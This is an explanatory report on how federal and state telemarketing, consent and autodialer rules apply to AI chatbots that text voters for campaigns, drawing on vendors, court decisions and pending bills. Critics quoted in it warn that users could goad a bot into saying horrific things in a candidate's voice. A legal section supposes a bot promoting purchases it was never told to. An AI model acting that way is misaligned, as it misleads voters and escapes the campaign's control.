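# Consent and telemarketing rules for AI campaign texting in the 2026 US midterms

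## How campaign texting bots work and which rules apply to a text

A campaign texting bot is an AI system that writes and sends a campaign's text replies to voters. It runs on a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and answers questions about a candidate using material the campaign has approved. A handful of US campaigns tried these bots in 2025. Many more started using them before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, in which voters chose the entire House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and many state officials.

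Congress wrote the main federal law on automated calls in 1991 to curb machines that dialed numbers in bulk and played recorded messages. A bot that answers a voter's text has no voice and does not choose whom to contact, so it fits that law poorly. Rules on sales calls, a few newer state laws on chatbots, and the conditions that phone companies set for bulk texting may also apply. How they apply depends on the details, especially who or what sends each message.

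### From the voter file to the conversation

An early large-scale case was the Wisconsin Supreme Court election of April 2026. Defend Our Courts, a Democratic-aligned political action committee (a group that raises and spends money to influence elections), hired a startup named Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. The texts supported the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, but did not come from Taylor's campaign. When asked about the bot, the campaign said it could not control outside groups, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

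Campaigns usually take the phone numbers for a program like this from a voter file, a database of public registration records to which parties and data firms add contact details. Some of the numbers come from voters themselves and others from data brokers. Sweeney and Visnaw, in *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters*, tested both kinds, without a bot. They sent inactive voters a single text about updating their registration, using voter-provided numbers in Rhode Island and brokers' numbers in Ohio. In Ohio, 5% of the people they texted updated their registration, compared with 4% of those they didn't text. The effect is small, but it means that bought numbers do reach people, including people who never gave a campaign their number.

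Next the campaign supplies the bot's material. Convos's clients feed in candidate biographies, policies and event information, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. For Wisconsin, the company used Taylor's voting history as a state legislator and policy positions, along with election details that voters asked about, Deseret News (2026) reported. Vendors call this step "training", which probably overstates it. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, published four days before the midterms, describes language models loaded with approved material and given instructions on how to engage voters. Tom Carroll, the chief executive of Convos, told Wisconsin Public Radio that the product differs from ChatGPT and Gemini because it relies only on its client's data. That limits the facts the bot is supposed to draw on, but a language model still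 composes the sentences and can get an approved fact wrong.

The campaign also chooses how the bot identifies itself. In Wisconsin, the bot identified itself as a "virtual assistant". The AI company aKillion and the texting platform Subtext announced a rival product, IONCandidate, in June 2026. It answers in the candidate's own voice, using a persona built from the candidate's platform and voting record.

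The campaign then sends the voter an opening text. Older campaign texts tended to be a block of information and a link. Convos advises its clients to write a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question, according to the NPR report *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026). One of the Wisconsin texts included the question "Got any questions about (Chris Taylor's) record and why it matters?" and an offer of help from the virtual assistant until election day.

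Who sends that opening text matters a good deal legally, and accounts differ. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist who directs the Center for Campaign Innovation, told Javaid that in almost all cases a person writes and sends it, and the AI replies only when the voter answers. This would follow the older practice of peer-to-peer (P2P) texting, in which a person presses a button to send each message of a mass mailing. Campaigns & Elections, however, described Convos's AI agent as sending the "starter texts" itself. The trade magazine's wording may have been imprecise, or Convos may have worked differently from most of the industry at that point.

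Most voters never answer campaign texts. Those who reply ask about polling places and events, give their opinion of the candidate, or ask the campaign to leave them alone. Carroll (2026) wrote in *Campaign texting now routine; managing responses is not*, an opinion piece for a New Jersey business journal, that a single mass text can bring in hundreds or thousands of replies in a short time, more than staff and volunteers can handle. The bot answers these replies for them, and Carroll promotes it as responding within 30 seconds and in any language.

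Many voters ask a campaign to stop texting them without typing the word STOP. Convos's other founder, Andrew Missey, told Campaigns & Elections that the system can recognize these requests from context. But campaigns often send texts from several numbers or through several vendors, and Carroll conceded that a voter who opts out with one number may keep receiving messages from another. This can happen even when the bot understands the request, if the second number runs on a separate list.

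The campaign keeps what voters write. Convos gives its clients reports on the questions and frustrations that come up most. IONCandidate adds every exchange to the individual voter's file, and campaigns can use the results to sort voters into audiences. For example, someone who asks the bot about property taxes may then hear more about them.

Subtext and aKillion promise that their system routes "sensitive or complex" conversations to a staff member. In the same announcement, they advertise a product that needs no manual oversight, so the software presumably decides which conversations a person sees.

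### How many texts, and how many replies

Nearly all the figures come from companies that sell the bots or from groups that hired them. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. Carroll told Javaid that it had reached roughly half that target by July. Vector Political, another bot company, reported 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations in 2026 as of July. Marty Santalucia, a partner there, estimated that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those go on to ten or more texts, and he said a few talk to the bot for hours.

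The other two programs with published figures drew fewer replies per text:

| Program | Texts or recipients | Reported replies | Replies per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector Political, 2026 to July | 2.5 million texts | 5–10% | 5,000–10,000 |
| Defend Our Courts and Convos, Wisconsin | more than 1.1 million voters | more than 10,000 | about 900 |
| aKillion and Subtext, one campaign | nearly 71,000 texts | 2% | 2,000 |

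Some of the spread probably comes from counting different things. If 5–10% of Vector's texts drew a reply, the firm received at least 125,000 replies, several times its count of conversations. The two figures are consistent if Vector counts only longer exchanges as conversations. The Wisconsin number is also ambiguous. Defend Our Courts told Wisconsin Public Radio that it was the number of people who responded, while Deseret News reported it as the number of conversations held in less than three weeks. If Deseret News is right, there was about one conversation per hundred voters, close to Vector's ratio.

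The aKillion figures need the same care. The company and its partner reported that a campaign of 71,000 texts brought in 115 contributions, and that nearly 14% of the people who "engaged" became donors. That implies roughly 820 engaged people, but a 2% response rate means about 1,400 replies. Perhaps the companies didn't count people who replied only to opt out as engaged. They also advertise a peak response rate of 4.77% as nearly five times the industry standard, but by Vector's account that rate would be slightly below normal.

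This example uses round numbers within Vector's ranges. A campaign sends 100,000 opening texts, with a person pressing the button for each. Of the voters who receive them, 7,000 reply, and 1,000 of those exchange ten or more texts with the bot. The 93,000 who don't reply get no texts from the bot. If the bot and voter take turns, the bot writes at least 5,000 texts in the long conversations, and at least 6,000 more if it answers everyone else who replied. The bot would then send at least 11,000 texts in total, compared with the 100,000 sent by people. At the Wisconsin rate there would be only about 900 replies, so the example assumes a relatively high reply rate.

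### Why campaigns want the bots, and why others object

The simplest reason campaigns use texting bots is to save labor. Wilson says generative AI helps them "do more with less". Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for a House seat in West Virginia, told CBS News of being "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block new data centers that lack their neighbors' support. Parsi's campaign still used texting bots, as one more way to make voters feel that someone was listening. The candidate called this probably the campaign's most complicated decision. Santalucia stresses that the bots let a campaign hear from more people in their own words than any earlier method did.

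Campaigns are also drawn to chatbots' potential to persuade voters. In *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, Myers and Rosenbluth reported on experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*. In one of them, a brief conversation with a trained chatbot was roughly four times as persuasive as a traditional television ad. But the participants had agreed to take part, while a campaign must first get strangers to answer, and in the example 93% do not. The Wisconsin result doesn't settle whether texting bots persuade voters either, because Taylor won by a wide margin that around 10,000 conversations could hardly have decided.

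Some of the sharpest criticism of texting bots comes from firms that sell texting without them, which have business as well as ethical reasons to object. Josh Justice, who runs the P2P platform Peerly, accepts AI for analyzing data or guiding volunteers but told Javaid that using it to communicate with voters is not ethical. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which does organizing and fundraising for progressives, worries that bots could give false answers and that users could goad them into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice. The second risk is greater for a persona like IONCandidate's than for an assistant that speaks about the candidate in the third person. Dietram Scheufele, who studies communication technology at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Wisconsin Public Radio that misinformation is old, but that spreading it at scale while responding to events almost in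 real time used to be very difficult.

The sellers and many of their critics favor a bot disclosure, a statement telling the recipient that the messages come from an AI system and not a person. Carroll told Deseret News that the approach works only if campaigns are open about it. Missey said that Convos encourages clients to disclose the bot in the opening text and that, anecdotally, some people talk longer when they know it is a bot. The two sides disagree about whether disclosure is enough. Justice thinks a disclaimer makes things "a lot better" but defeats the original purpose of this kind of texting, which was to put volunteers in touch with voters.

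A vendor's encouragement also guarantees little. Santalucia acknowledged that clients do not like to say publicly that they use the bots, partly to protect their methods and partly because nobody knows how voters will react. This makes it hard to tell who uses them. Experts told Javaid that Republicans were adopting AI faster than Democrats, but Parsi's campaign and the Wisconsin program were both on the Democratic side.

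Some people object to the texts more than to the bots. Stefanie Party of Cleveland, Ohio, who got up to five political messages a day, told Javaid that it was impossible to know who was on the other end, whatever the AI claimed. Jessica Alter, co-founder of the Democratic-leaning nonprofit Tech for Campaigns, argued that overuse had already spoiled texting as a channel and that AI was a poor way to fix it. For these critics, a bot disclosure solves little. A rule requiring campaigns to get permission before texting would help, and whether such a rule exists depends on several bodies of law.

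### Who governs what

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) is the main federal law on automated calls and texts. It requires prior express consent, meaning permission given beforehand, for calls to mobile phones made with an artificial or recorded voice or an autodialer, which the act defines in terms of a random or sequential number generator. A text sent with an autodialer is called a robotext and needs the same consent, but many mass texts are sent without one.

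The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) writes the rules under the TCPA and issues declaratory rulings, which formally state how it interprets an existing law or rule. *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules*, an FCC guide that the agency last reviewed in March 2025, states that campaign texts sent with an autodialer need consent but those sent manually do not. The guide covers AI only where it generates a voice, and neither that passage nor the distinction between autodialed and manual texts covers software that writes a text.

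The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a small role in campaign texting because it regulates selling. It enforces the Telemarketing Sales Rule, manages the National Do Not Call Registry and can act against deceptive practices in commerce. A text that asks for a vote is not a sales pitch, and campaign calls and texts are exempt from the registry.

Some states restrict sales calls and texts more tightly than Congress does. Deseret News reported that 29 states had banned political deepfakes or required a label on them by May 2026, but those laws cover AI-made images, video and voices, not how a chatbot describes a candidate. Javaid reported in July that campaigns in North Dakota and California had to identify a virtual assistant in their first message, and that New Jersey might soon require disclosure too.

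Phone carriers set their own rules for texts on their networks, and they can block a message even if it breaks no law. They require campaigns to register with The Campaign Registry, which vets bulk senders, according to *Political Text Messaging*, a guide from the texting vendor Call Loop. Registration makes carriers' spam filters less likely to catch a campaign's texts.

The campaign with 100,000 opening texts must work out which of its messages need the voter's permission and which must carry a notice that a machine wrote them. Permission matters mainly for the opening texts, since those go to people who may never have asked to hear from the campaign, while the notice matters mainly for the roughly 11,000 texts the bot writes to people who answered.

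## Why most telemarketing rules do not cover campaign texts

The strictest federal limits on unwanted calls and texts apply to selling. A shoe company generally must not call or text anyone on the National Do Not Call Registry, and it needs a signed agreement before it can send offers with an autodialer. Neither rule applies to a campaign that sends 100,000 people a first text asking for their vote, because of how the FCC and the FTC define the messages they regulate.

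### How the two agencies define selling

The FCC's rules use three overlapping terms. eCFR's *Delivery restrictions*, a page in the government's online edition of federal regulations, gave these definitions in July 2026:

- *Telemarketing* means initiating a call or message to encourage "the purchase or rental of, or investment in, property, goods, or services".
- An *advertisement* is material that advertises "the commercial availability or quality of any property, goods, or services".
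- A *telephone solicitation* is a telemarketing call or message, with three exceptions. It does not include messages to people who gave permission beforehand, messages to people who have an established business relationship with the sender, or messages from tax-exempt nonprofits.

The Wisconsin text that asked voters whether they had questions about Chris Taylor's record meets part of the definition of telemarketing, since someone initiated a message and sent it to a person. But it doesn't have the required purpose, because a vote is not a purchase, rental or investment. The text is not an advertisement either, because it doesn't offer anything for sale. A telephone solicitation must have the same selling purpose as telemarketing, so the text falls outside that term too. The campaign therefore doesn't need to prove that it is a nonprofit or that it knows the voter.

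The FTC's definition of telemarketing is slightly wider. eCFR's *Telemarketing Sales Rule* defines it as an organized effort to get people to buy something or make "a charitable contribution", carried out by telephone and with more than one interstate call. A large texting program may well be organized enough to qualify, but asking for a vote is not asking for a purchase or a charitable contribution. Campaigns can also argue that the definition excludes texts, because it refers to telephone calls and doesn't mention texts.

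People often call this the political exemption, although none of these definitions mentions politics. The FTC proposed an explicit exemption for fundraising for political clubs, committees and parties but dropped it from its final rule (Federal Register, 2003). One commenter, Hudson Bay, had argued that giving parties and religious groups better access to the public than others was unconstitutional. The FTC decided to cover every caller within its jurisdiction and to consider each call's purpose. Campaigns therefore have no general immunity, and a campaign text that sells something can be telemarketing.

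### What campaigns can skip, and what they can't

Four duties in the FCC's rules depend on these definitions:

| Duty | Messages that trigger it | What the sender must do |
|---|---|---|
| National Do Not Call Registry | Telephone solicitations | Leave registered numbers alone |
| Calling hours | Telephone solicitations | Send nothing before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m., recipient's time |
| Written consent | Advertising or telemarketing that uses an autodialer or an artificial or recorded voice | Get a signed agreement first |
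| Company-specific do-not-call list | Telemarketing, and some recorded calls to landlines | Honor a request within 10 business days and keep to it for five years |

A text that only asks for a vote triggers none of these telemarketing rules. The FCC has written into its rules that the National Do Not Call Registry protects people from marketing texts as well as calls, according to Advertising Law Updates' *FCC Rule Imposes New ‘One-to-One’ Consent Requirements for Robocalls, Robotexts*. But signing up has no effect on campaigns, as an expert told Michigan voters shortly before the midterms in CBS News' *Political texts and calls flood Michigan voters' phones as Election Day approaches* (2026).

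Under the TCPA's basic consent rule, a political robotext needs only prior express consent, which the FCC's rules don't define and which need not be in writing. A voter who gives a canvasser a number and says "sure, text me" has probably given that consent without signing anything. The separate written-consent rule is stricter. It requires prior express written consent, an agreement that the recipient signs on paper or electronically. The agreement must give the phone number, authorize a particular seller to send marketing by autodialer or artificial voice, and state that nobody has to sign in order to buy something.

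The TCPA's other duties apply even when the caller or texter isn't selling anything. A campaign still needs prior express consent for a robotext or an artificial-voice call to a mobile phone, and it must stop when the recipient withdraws that consent. Recorded calls must identify the caller. The FCC also limits a campaign to three recorded calls to a landline in 30 days unless the recipient consents. In its guide for campaigns, the FCC writes that senders "must" honor an opt-out request if the text required consent, and that campaigns in general "should" honor a reply of STOP.

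*Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order for the FCC's meeting of 30 September 2026, continues to build on the same definitions. It classifies any robocall or robotext without advertising or telemarketing as "informational". An autodialed request for a vote would therefore be in the same class as a fraud alert or an appointment reminder.

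### Donations, hats, surveys and memberships

Under the FCC's definitions, a campaign's request for a donation is fairly clearly not telemarketing, because the donor buys nothing. The FTC explained in 2003 that it did not consider political fundraising to be within its own telemarketing rule, although the rule defines a charitable contribution as "any donation or gift of money or any other thing of value", which, read literally, includes $10 for a Senate candidate. The FTC pointed out that the common law generally does not treat gifts for political ends as charitable, and that Congress regulates political fundraising separately. The question is reasonably settled for candidates, though the answer rests more on the FTC's explanation than on the words of the rule.

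The rules are less settled for other groups that campaign. The law firm Venable (2003) wrote that the FTC's definition appeared to cover fundraising by any nonprofit, including social welfare organizations and trade associations. The FTC has no jurisdiction over the nonprofits themselves, but it does over the companies they hire. According to an FTC compliance guide, for-profit fundraisers for charities can ignore the national do-not-call registry but must keep to permitted calling hours and maintain a do-not-call list for each organization. A texting vendor raising money for an issue group might have the same duties.

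An offer of campaign merchandise is much closer to ordinary selling. A text offering a $30 hat encourages the purchase of goods, and the FCC's definition of telemarketing has no exception for campaign merchandise. Putting the offer in a political message doesn't avoid the written-consent rule, which covers any autodialed text that "includes or introduces an advertisement". The FTC addressed a very similar situation in 2003, when it said that the Telemarketing Sales Rule applies if a for-profit telemarketer sells goods for a political club.

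It is unclear how the rules apply to campaign merchandise. Tax-exempt nonprofits are outside the definition of telephone solicitation and need only express consent for autodialed marketing, but the FCC's rules don't define "tax-exempt nonprofit" or state whether a candidate's committee qualifies. The definitions also don't settle whether a $30 donation counts as a purchase if the campaign presents the hat as a thank-you gift.

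A genuine opinion survey is not telemarketing, but a survey that leads into a sales pitch is. In *Telemarketing Tips*, Cohen (2015) discussed the FTC's dispute with Caribbean Cruise Line and warned that companies may not telemarket "under the guise of exempt political calls". The federal definitions can be read either way when a survey sells nothing to the voter but collects answers to sell to someone else. The voter buys nothing, which suggests that the survey is exempt. However, if the answers are sold to an insurance company looking for customers, a regulator could argue that the survey's purpose was always to encourage purchases.

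An issue group that sells memberships raises a similar problem, because dues look like a purchase if they pay for a magazine and discounts, but like a gift if they simply support the cause. Even if the dues are a purchase, a tax-exempt group avoids the registry and the calling hours, which apply only to telephone solicitations. It must still keep a company-specific list, because that duty covers all telemarketing and has no exception for nonprofits. The FTC has advised that its own rule generally does not restrict nonprofits' legitimate fundraising, but this doesn't exempt a company that the group hires.

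### When the bot starts selling

The law is least settled when a bot starts promoting purchases without being told to. Suppose a voter asks about property taxes, and the bot answers and then adds a link to the campaign's online store. That reply is itself a message that encourages a purchase, so it looks like telemarketing even though the opening text was not. But the FCC's definition of telemarketing depends on purpose. A campaign that never told its bot to sell anything could argue that it had no such purpose, and it is unclear under that definition whose purpose counts when software writes the text.

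Whether the registry applies also depends on who brought up the store. Under the FCC's rules, a person who asks about an organization's products has an established business relationship with it for three months, but a question about property taxes does not create one. If the voter asks where to buy a shirt, the bot's answer is therefore not a telephone solicitation, and the registry does not prohibit it.

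The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule covers sales pitches that follow something else, which it calls upselling. The FTC's compliance guide gives the example of an exempt customer service call that turns into a sales call, where the pitch is subject to the rule. A campaign bot that drifts into selling is much like this, but the rule defines upselling as happening "during a single telephone call", and it isn't clear that a text conversation, which can go on for days, would count as one. Campaigns can mostly avoid the question by keeping the store out of the bot's material and instructing it not to bring up purchases.

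### State laws and bills

Most state telemarketing laws that cover texts are also about selling. Texas extended its telephone solicitation law to texts on 1 September 2025. The law now covers texts that a seller or salesperson sends to get someone to "purchase, rent, claim, or receive" a product or service (Morgan Lewis, *Texas Telephone Solicitation Law Now Covers Text Messages*, 2025). A request for a vote doesn't fit that wording. The offer of a free yard sign might, since the recipient would "claim" or "receive" it, but the campaign would first have to count as a seller. Mistakes could be expensive because the change created a broad right to sue and lets the same person recover more than once (Hutnik, Wainwright and Donahue, *Texas Mini-TCPA Law*, 2025).

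Florida's Telephone Solicitation Act covers texts that solicit sales of consumer goods or services and texts that gather information for such sales. The second category could include a survey whose answers go to an insurer. The Act does not cover a text that only asks for a vote.

Unlike most telemarketing rules, section 17538.41 of the California Business and Professions Code covers campaign texts. It prohibits candidates and political committees in the state from sending text advertisements to Californians' mobile phones, including those that promote "a political purpose or objective". The main exception is for a campaign that has an "existing relationship" with the recipient and offers a way to opt out. Read literally, the law bans a first text to a stranger. Yet campaigns were inundating California voters with messages by August 2026, according to LAist's *Tired of the political texts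 on your phone?* (2026). One possible reason is that the section doesn't define an existing relationship, so a party might claim one with all its registered members. A violation is a misdemeanor, but it is unclear how often, if ever, prosecutors have charged a campaign.

A bill to tighten the California law stalled in 2026. It would have banned text advertisements, including political ones, between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., even if the recipient had agreed to receive them. Recipients could have sued for at least $500 per message. Two Assembly committees approved the bill with a single vote against, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1865* (2026). The Appropriations Committee held it on 14 May, which usually ends a bill's chances for the session.

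The New Hampshire General Court's *HB 1154-FN* (2026) would have added a "political candidate's message" to the advertisements that nobody may text without permission, with some exceptions for existing relationships and publicly listed numbers. It would also have barred senders from switching numbers to get around an opt-out. Repeated violations could have been a felony, which seems harsh for campaign texts. The bill had sponsors from both parties, but lawmakers referred it for further study on 19 February 2026, according to PRIA's bill tracker, *restricting the texting of unsolicited advertisements, including political campaigns*.

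A newer Illinois proposal, HB 5840, is based on opting out. Representative Bob Morgan promoted it two weeks after the midterms, complaining that political spam texts were "completely out of control". *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) describes a free registry, run by the state attorney general, for residents who don't want unsolicited mass political texts. Campaigns and vendors could not knowingly use a listed number, and they would have to process other opt-outs within 24 hours. Vendors could no longer treat an opt-out reply as proof that a number is active. The bill had not become law as of 18 November 2026.

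An earlier Illinois bill came closer to naming texting bots. As introduced, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB2435* (2025) required consent before anyone used "a computer program designed to mimic a human operator" to sell goods or services. It covered only sales, and House amendments shifted its focus to automatic dialing. The House passed it 113–0 in April 2025, but it stalled in the Senate.

### Should campaigns be exempt?

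The main argument for the exemption is free speech. The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC, 2025) urged lawmakers to exempt political messages because rules against commercial spam can chill constitutionally protected speech. It also opposed separate do-not-call registries in each state, arguing that the paperwork would burden small campaigns most. The association is not neutral, since many consultants make money from texting. Still, a consent requirement probably would hurt newcomers most. An incumbent already has a list of supporters who agreed to hear from the campaign, while a first-time candidate has to contact strangers, and texts are cheaper than most alternatives.

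The argument against exempting campaign texts from most telemarketing rules is that voters have no effective way to refuse them. *Political texts are surging in 2026* (Mesmer, 2026) put the number of political texts in the tens of billions. Replying STOP should remove a voter from one campaign's list. But *'There's no way to stop them'* (Drusch, 2026) reported that the voter's phone number stays in the voter file, where later campaigns and outside groups will find it. The voter would have to opt out again with each new sender.

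A registry like the one proposed in Illinois would address that problem because it attaches the refusal to the phone number. It is also easier to defend on free-speech grounds than New Hampshire's consent requirement, since campaigns could still text anyone who had not objected. The consultants' complaint about paperwork is stronger against 50 state registries than against one. AAPC wants a chance to correct violations before a lawsuit, and the Illinois bill includes a version of this, though AAPC opposes private lawsuits altogether.

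*H.B. No. 4960*, a Texas bill by Phelan, proposed penalties for mass political texts that lacked required disclosures. Texas Policy Research opposed the bill because fines of up to $10,000 per message could deter grassroots campaigns from speaking. It suggested opt-in or opt-out systems for voters as a less intrusive alternative.

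## When a text counts as an autodialed call

Most telemarketing rules don't cover a text that only asks for a vote, but the TCPA's consent rule isn't limited to sales messages. The National Consumer Law Center's *Reply Comments* (2025) point out that Congress found in 1991 that people considered automated calls a nuisance "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message". Section 227(b), which contains the consent rule, therefore covers "any call" to a mobile phone made with an "automatic telephone dialing system", the act's term for an autodialer.

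A campaign text breaks that rule only if it counts as a call and comes from an autodialer. Most courts would still treat a text as a call under this section. But since the Supreme Court interpreted the definition of an autodialer in 2021, federal appeals courts have held that equipment that texts people from an existing list isn't an autodialer.

### Is a text a call?

The TCPA does not define "call", and nobody had yet sent a text message when Congress passed it. The FCC announced in 2003 that the word covers both voice calls and texts. In its *Comment In re Delete, Delete, Delete* (2025), the Institute for Free Speech asked the FCC to reconsider, objecting that the agency had not analyzed the statute's wording. Courts had mostly accepted the FCC's reading. The Ninth Circuit did so in 2009 and the Sixth Circuit in 2015, both under *Chevron* deference, which required judges to accept an agency's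 reasonable reading of an unclear law.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether a text counts as a call under the TCPA. In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), it wrote that a text qualifies as a call but noted that this was "undisputed" in the case. In 2021, it assumed that the TCPA covers texts "without considering or resolving" the issue, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) recounts.

Two later Supreme Court decisions took away much of the FCC reading's authority. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference. *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) held that the Hobbs Act does not require trial courts to follow FCC orders in lawsuits between private parties. Many judges had thought it did, because the act sends direct challenges to those orders to the appeals courts. The case concerned unsolicited faxes, and the trial court had followed an FCC ruling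 that the TCPA does not cover faxes received through an online service. Trial courts must now interpret the TCPA themselves, and they must respect the agency's view but need not adopt it.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, Arizona and other western states, has since reconsidered the question in *Howard v. Republican National Committee* (2026). In October 2020 the Republican National Committee sent Jacob Howard, an Arizona resident, an unsolicited text with a link for finding early voting locations and a video of Ivanka Trump. The court concluded that this text was a call, even without deferring to the FCC. It relied partly on ordinary meaning, since a dictionary of the period defined a call as communicating or trying to communicate with someone by telephone. It also considered the act's purpose of protecting privacy. An arriving text usually lights up the screen, makes a sound or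 vibrates, which intrudes on the recipient much as a ringing phone does. The court found it irrelevant that people can silence their notifications, because a phone call is still a call when the ringer is off.

Howard lost anyway. The lawsuit was about the recorded voice in the video, which played only if the recipient tapped it. The court did not consider whether the committee had used an autodialer.

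Six months later the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held that texts are not "telephone calls" under another part of the TCPA, the do-not-call provisions in section 227(c). In *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services* (July 2026), people had sued under that section over marketing texts from a company that provides at-home sleep tests. Section 227(c) allows a lawsuit by anyone who has received "more than one telephone call" in 12 months in violation of the FCC's do-not-call rules.

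According to the National Law Review, the court reasoned that "telephone call" ordinarily meant a communication by sound in 1991, and that other provisions of the act mention a call "or message" where this one mentions only calls. The judges also rejected an argument based on the FCC's view, citing *McLaughlin* and writing that "we aren't bound by the FCC's interpretation", according to Burr & Forman's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Do Not Support TCPA Claim*.

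The two courts interpreted different provisions, although Kirkland & Ellis (2026) describe their decisions as a circuit split. Section 227(b) applies to messages on any subject, while section 227(c) covers solicitations. *Steidinger* therefore changes little for a campaign that sells nothing, even in Wisconsin, where Defend Our Courts ran its bot. American Legal Blogger (2026) stresses that the ruling concerns only the right to sue under section 227(c)(5). The National Consumer Law Center's *Best Practices Today's Fast Changing TCPA Environment* notes that the Seventh Circuit had treated texts as calls in earlier TCPA cases.

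Courts could still extend the reasoning to section 227(b). If a "telephone call" meant a communication by sound in 1991, a defendant can argue that a "call" did too. In *Davis v. CVS Pharmacy* (2025, reproduced on FindLaw), a Florida federal court relied on everyday speech, agreeing with CVS that nobody would write "John called Sue" to mean that John had sent Sue a text. Congress also mentions text messages separately from calls in the TCPA's provision on caller identification, which suggests that it considers them different.

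But section 227(b) also covers calls to pagers, and many pagers in 1991 showed a number and carried no voice. That makes it harder to argue that a call under this section has to involve sound. Given this and the Ninth Circuit's decision, campaigns can reasonably assume for now that their texts are calls.

Trial courts have disagreed since *McLaughlin* about whether section 227(c) covers texts. Three had excluded them by November 2025, according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *TCPA* (2025), and a later scoreboard in the National Law Review lists at least six such decisions. In June 2026, a federal court in Pennsylvania ruled that the section does cover texts, relying on the phrase "call or message", which the Seventh Circuit had used against the plaintiffs. The court reasoned that the phrase showed Congress wanted to regulate more than voice, and that a text is a message delivered by telephone (Fox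 Rothschild, *Courts Divided Over Whether Text Messages Are Telephone Calls Under TCPA*).

One of the decisions excluding texts, from Georgia, was on appeal to the Eleventh Circuit by March 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Courts in Eleventh Circuit Find No Private Right of Action* (2026). That court does not appear to have ruled by early December. The FCC has kept to its position. Its order released on 1 October 2026 still applies its consent rules to an "informational call or text message", according to the law firm Wiley's alert *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*.

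### What the Supreme Court decided about autodialers

The dispute over the meaning of "call" would matter much more to campaigns if their texting software were an autodialer. The TCPA defines an autodialer as equipment with the "capacity" to do two things: "store or produce" the telephone numbers it will call, "using a random or sequential number generator", and then dial them.

A sequential generator might start at 608-555-0000 and count up to 608-555-9999, and a random one would produce the same 10,000 numbers in no particular order. Telemarketers once used such machines to reach people whose numbers they didn't have. The machines also called hospitals and emergency lines, and could tie up every line of a business with consecutive numbers.

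*Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) concerned a very different kind of system, which sent an automatic text when someone logged in to a Facebook account from an unrecognized browser. Noah Duguid had never signed up for Facebook but kept getting these alerts, even after he asked the company to stop. The Supreme Court suggested that a previous holder of his phone number might have given it to Facebook, Courthouse News reported. In any case, the system took the number from its records rather than generating it.

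The case depended on what the phrase about a number generator modifies. Duguid argued that it modifies only "produce", so equipment that could store and dial telephone numbers would be an autodialer even without a generator. Facebook's system did both. Facebook argued that the phrase also modifies "store".

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the Court, agreed with Facebook. She began with the series-qualifier canon, a rule of interpretation under which a phrase at the end of a list of parallel verbs normally applies to all of them. She gave the example of a teacher who forbids students to "complete or check" graded homework using online help sites. It would be strange to read that as a ban on completing homework altogether. The comma before "using" also supported this reading, because it separates the phrase from the nearest verb and suggests that the phrase applies to both verbs.

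The Court then reasoned that Congress was trying to stop machines from dialing emergency lines by accident, so the ban made sense if it covered only equipment with a number generator. Duguid's reading would extend the ban to almost any modern mobile phone, since a phone can store numbers and dial them automatically. An ordinary person could then break the law by using speed dial or an automatic text reply.

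All nine justices ruled for Facebook, and Sotomayor wrote the opinion for eight of them. Samuel Alito agreed only with the result and warned against treating rules like the series-qualifier canon as rigid, a disagreement noted in the headline of ABA Journal's *Supreme Court rules for Facebook in dispute over texts*.

A device that "merely stores and then automatically dials" telephone numbers is not an autodialer, according to a Gibson Dunn (2021) client summary, so automatic dialing alone is not enough. Shanor observed in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban* that the technology still covered by the ban was becoming obsolete.

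The FCC had earlier read the definition more broadly, and a trade group petitioned it in 2012 to reconsider. TCPAWorld's *FCC DISMISSES 11 TCPA-related PETITIONS* explains that the courts had already rejected the broader reading when the agency dismissed that petition in May 2026.

### Shuffled lists and footnote 7

Duguid objected to Facebook's reading because it is easy to see how a machine could *produce* telephone numbers with a number generator, but hard to see how it could *store* them with one. The Court answered in footnote 7 that an autodialer might use a random number generator to choose the order in which it picks numbers from a "preproduced list", and then store those numbers to dial later.

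Plaintiffs soon argued that equipment is an autodialer if it uses a number generator to shuffle a contact list or to number the contacts in sequence. Plenty of marketing software does this. Under that reading, much of the equipment that *Duguid* seemed to exclude would still be an autodialer.

Three appeals courts have turned down versions of this argument:

- In *Beal v. Outfield Brew House* (2022), the Eighth Circuit considered software that picked customers at random from a bar's contact list and sent them promotions. It held that picking an existing number is not producing one.
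- In *Borden v. eFinancial* (2022), the plaintiff had entered a phone number in an insurance website's form and then received marketing texts. The complaint alleged that the sender's software used a sequential number generator to decide whom to text when. The Ninth Circuit held that an autodialer must generate random or sequential *telephone* numbers, and that numbers used to put a list in order don't count.
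- In *Soliman v. Subway* (2024), the Second Circuit reached the same conclusion about promotional texts sent to a stored list.

The plaintiffs' best point is that the statute refers to a "number generator", not a "telephone number generator". The Ninth Circuit replied that "number" means a telephone number throughout the rest of the definition, so a different meaning in this one phrase would be odd. Footnote 7 also supports the plaintiffs less than it seems to. The Court took its example from a brief about older equipment, in which the machine itself had generated the numbers on the "preproduced list". And if shuffling a list were enough to make a system an autodialer, Facebook could have won in the Supreme Court and then lost over a minor detail of its software.

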